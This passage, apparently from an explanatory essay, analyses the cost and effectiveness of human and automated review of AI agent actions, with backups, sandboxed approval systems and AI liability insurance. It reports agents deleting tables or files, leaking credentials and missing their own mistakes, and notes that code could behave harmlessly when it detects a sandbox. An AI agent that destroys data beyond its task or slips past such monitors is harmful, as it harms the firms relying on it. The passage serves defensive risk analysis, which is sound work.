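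If the review costs $80 and reach is 100%, it breaks even at a catch rate of about 1.2%. Even at a catch rate of 13.6%, it prevents $878 of expected loss, 11 times its cost. The review is worth buying, but the company would be wrong to treat the migration as safe afterwards, because 86% of the expected loss remains.

None of these rates comes from reviewing migrations. The $710 is the least realistic figure because the DataSync user asked for the migration, so auto mode may allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case, in which a user told an agent to run a database migration and the command for it also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, running on an OpenAI model instead of its usual one, allowed the command. If an automated reviewer allows every migration that users ask for, the whole $6,453 remains.

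### What a second check adds

It is tempting to estimate the effect of two checks by multiplying their miss rates. The correct formula is slightly different:

Share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

The two calculations agree only if the checks make their mistakes independently. In Anthropic's trial, the testers and the automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so we can see how far their mistakes overlapped:

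| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The automated reviewer stopped 937 commands and missed 116. The testers refused only six of those it missed, about 5%, bringing the total stopped to 943. If the same improvement applied to DataSync, it would reduce the remaining loss by about $37, less than half the cost of an $80 review. A 15-second check costing $0.33 would be worthwhile.

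If the mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The shortfall is probably not due to chance. Some commands presumably look harmless to both people and models.

Assuming that misses are independent makes little difference here because the testers caught so few commands. With better reviewers, it can be a serious error. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions and a person catches 60%. If their misses are independent, 4.4% of harmful actions get past both. But if the person catches only 20% of what the automated reviewer misses, 8.8% get past both, twice as many.

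The trial didn't test how well people would do if they saw only the cases that an automated reviewer sent them. The testers saw each dangerous command among routine prompts, whereas someone who gets three unusual requests a week has more time and more reason to be suspicious.

A person who sees only flagged actions can't catch any of the 116 that the automated reviewer allowed. They can only correct false alarms or let through some of the 937 it caught. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the overreach that a model passed to them. If they approved the same share of the 937, only 505 would stay blocked, and the catch rate would fall from 89% to 48%. This isn't a forecast, because the two studies are too different, but it shows that sending flagged actions to a person can weaken protection. A person can add protection only by checking some of the actions that the automated reviewer allowed.

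*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to think that people can catch what models miss. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Claude Sonnet. But the people and the model were often wrong on different questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

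The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). A person may therefore be a better second check than another company's model.

This benefit is harder to get in practice. None of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between the two answers reliably beat the better source alone. Showing people the model's suggestions also seemed to make them worse at correcting it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they chose from its suggested answers. The study doesn't show that the suggestions caused the drop, but the result supports having people decide before they see the model's suggestions.

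### Why the worst losses can survive good review

Expected loss falls in proportion to the catch rate, but tail loss may not fall at all. Suppose the DataSync task has a 22.1% chance of failing and costing $29,200, and otherwise costs nothing. With full reach, review has these effects:

| Catch rate | Chance of a loss | Expected loss | Tail loss (CVaR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 22.1% | $6,453 | $29,200 |
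| 13.6% | 19.1% | $5,575 | $29,200 |
| 59.7% | 8.9% | $2,601 | $29,200 |
| 89% | 2.4% | $710 | $14,200 |

As long as more than 5% of tasks end in a loss, each of the worst 5% costs $29,200. The average loss across that worst 5% therefore starts to fall only when the catch rate exceeds about 77%.

Xu and colleagues report a tail loss of about $18,327 for this task, which is inconsistent with their other figures. If 22.1% of tasks fail at an average cost of $29,200, the worst 5% of cases must cost at least $29,200 on average.

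Real failures also vary in size. If reviewers miss the few largest, they can stop most failures and still leave most of the loss.

Losses at different firms can also happen together. If thousands of companies use the same AI model and an update makes it worse at recognising live databases, they may all lose data in the same week. An insurer normally relies on bad luck at one customer being offset by good luck at others. Xu and colleagues show why this fails when one event affects everyone. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches:

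q × (1 − q) × (L₁ − L₀)²

Here q is the probability of a faulty update, and L₁ and L₀ are the average losses per customer with and without one. If q is 1%, L₁ is $50,000 and L₀ is $1,000, the standard deviation is about $4,900 per customer, and adding customers won't reduce it. An insurer with less than $50,000 available per customer would have about a 1% chance of being unable to pay every claim.

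Human review offers limited protection against such an event. Reviewers at every affected firm would face a surge of harmful requests at once, and an automated reviewer that runs on the faulty model might fail too.

### Making a failure cheaper

Backups reduce the size of a loss, so they can lower tail loss even when review doesn't. Suppose restoring the database after a failed migration reduces the company's cost from $29,200 to $3,000 in downtime and re-entered records. Without any review, the expected loss then falls from $6,453 to $663, and the tail loss falls to $3,000. If the restore fails one time in ten, the expected loss is about $1,240 and the tail loss about $14,600. Testing the backup is therefore worth far more than the small change in expected loss.

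Xu and colleagues also give great weight to whether an action can be undone. They rate irreversibility from 0 to 1, with 0.90 for the DataSync migration and 0.20 for a database insert that can be rolled back. Giving the migration the lower score in their formula would reduce its expected loss to about $2,040. The scores are judgements, but expected loss surely does rise when an action is harder to undo.

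Delaying an action's final effect gives people time to notice a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user reviews them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong.

Wu and colleagues compared YoloFS with Caper, their own system, which checks a command's effects before making them permanent. Caper runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access and records what changes. A separate model reads a short report of the effects, then allows the command or discards the changes.

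In 102 test tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Without approval or undo, 73 of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 36 with YoloFS and 8 with Caper. Caper blocked the harmless version of the command in only one of 102 matching tasks. In a larger set of tasks, its approval decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, and using it cost about two cents per task.

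YoloFS did worse mainly because the agent had to recognise its own mistakes. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. YoloFS is designed to have a user review the changes at the end of a session, which could catch some of what the agent missed, but the comparison doesn't appear to include that review.

Undo also can't reverse some harms, such as an agent sending a password to a stranger. On 682 tasks with more varied kinds of harm, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent, though a gap this small could also be chance. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

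A trial run has limits too. Caper covers only shell commands and can't try out a bank transfer. Malicious code could also detect that it is running in an isolated copy of the system and do nothing harmful until it reaches the real one. Wu and colleagues didn't test against this kind of attack.

Spending limits are better suited to payments. If an agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day and someone notices a fault within three days, the loss can't exceed $6,000. The limit has to apply to the total paid out, as the Citigroup order showed. A database migration can have a similar limit if the agent changes 1% of the records and then waits while someone checks them. A failure at that point might cost about $300 instead of $29,200, if the check finds it.

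Narrow permissions can make a loss impossible, as they would have at PocketOS. But the DataSync agent needs permission to rewrite the records, so the company has to rely on backups, small batches and review.

### Who pays for what is left

The company using the agent usually bears the loss unless a contract or an insurance policy provides otherwise. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a product's failure, such as lost business. Some providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, promise to cover certain claims against their customers, but Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe these promises as narrow in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. The promises mainly cover legal claims over intellectual property or a model's output, so they are unlikely to cover the loss of a database that the customer's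 own agent has wiped.

A company can try to recover its loss from the agent's developer. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely dispute, in which the company blames the developer and the developer says the company set the agent up wrongly. Records of what the agent did and who approved it then matter a great deal.

Cyber insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. Policies generally assume that an intruder got in, but an agent that deletes records with a valid key isn't an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses PocketOS to illustrate the problem. The law firm Morgan Lewis raises a similar concern in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) and advises companies to check whether their cover depends on an outside attacker, malicious intent or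 unauthorised credentials.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover 52.7% of these and excluded 19.7%. The other 27.5% were "silent", meaning that the policy neither clearly covered nor excluded the loss.

These percentages describe what insurers advertise, not how often they pay claims. Leung and colleagues used public materials and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They treat their count as an upper bound because the signed contract may be stricter.

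From January 2026, American insurers could add standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk that excludes certain generative AI losses from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, filed a much broader AI exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors. The law firm Fenwick warns that changes to separate policies can leave some losses that no policy covers.

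Specialist insurers, by contrast, advertise cover for failures by AI agents. Leung and colleagues list policies from Armilla, with limits of up to $25 million, and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with limits of up to $50 million. But neither has published a history of claims and losses, so buyers know little about how the policies will work in practice.

Even when an insurance policy covers a loss, the customer pays part of it. In Xu and colleagues' model, a coding company with $35,000 of assets at risk has a policy with a $1,750 deductible and a $28,000 limit. If the company loses $29,200 and the records clearly show that the agent was responsible, the insurer pays $27,450 and the company pays the remaining $1,750.

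A sublimit, which is a lower cap on one kind of claim, can reverse that split. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. If the coding company's policy reduced its limit for AI claims in the same proportion, the insurer would pay $2,800 and the company $26,400. If the policy excluded AI claims, the company would pay all $29,200.

Insurance also costs more than the average loss it covers. Xu and colleagues calculate a premium of $12,324 for DataSync, nearly twice the expected loss, partly because the insurer must hold reserves for bad years. With the corrected tail loss of $29,200, their formula gives a premium of about $15,600. A company would do better to try an $80 review and a tested backup before paying that much.

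Moving a loss to an insurer doesn't guarantee that the insurer can pay, because it may charge too little. When Xu and colleagues simulated whole portfolios with the same allowance for tail loss, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of runs. A much larger allowance raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The simulated insurers had no outside capital or reinsurance, so the results exaggerate how often insurers would fail.

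Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses across insurers when a faulty model update affects many customers at once. They consider industry pools, bonds that pay out after a defined event, and a government guarantee. Bonds would need an agreed trigger, and a trigger such as an outage at an AI provider may not closely match customers' losses. Until such arrangements exist, insurers are likely to cap or exclude these losses, leaving the companies that use the model to pay for whatever isn't covered.

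### When cover depends on human review

Insurers have begun to distinguish AI systems with meaningful human oversight from fully autonomous ones, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson in *When AI goes off-script*. Review could therefore help a company even where it prevents little loss, by lowering the premium or making the company insurable at all.

The most specific published requirements come from AIUC-1, a standard linked to AIUC's insurance. AIUC's founder told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists one such step, an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. The Cloud Security Alliance says the standard's accountability section covers formal approval processes and plans for AI failures.

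An alert is weaker than review before a loss, because the person may see it after the agent has acted. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* comes closer to such review. It advises customers to pause high-risk operations until someone has reviewed them, and to record who approved each one and when. This is technical guidance, not a condition of insurance.

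The insurance contract, not a certification standard, determines whether an insurer can refuse a claim because nobody reviewed the action. Xu and colleagues propose making cover conditional on meeting any legal duty of human oversight. Under such a clause, if an employee switched off a required approval step to save time, the company could lose its insurance cover as well as its database.

An insurer also learns very little about the risk from a requirement for human approval unless it knows the catch rate. With the corrected tail loss, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a premium of about $14,700 for DataSync if reviewers stop 13.6% of failures and about $11,500 if they stop 59.7%. Two companies with these catch rates could both truthfully say that a person approves every migration. An insurer that tested their reviewers with planted errors could charge them different prices, and the company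 with the weaker reviewers would have a financial reason to improve them.
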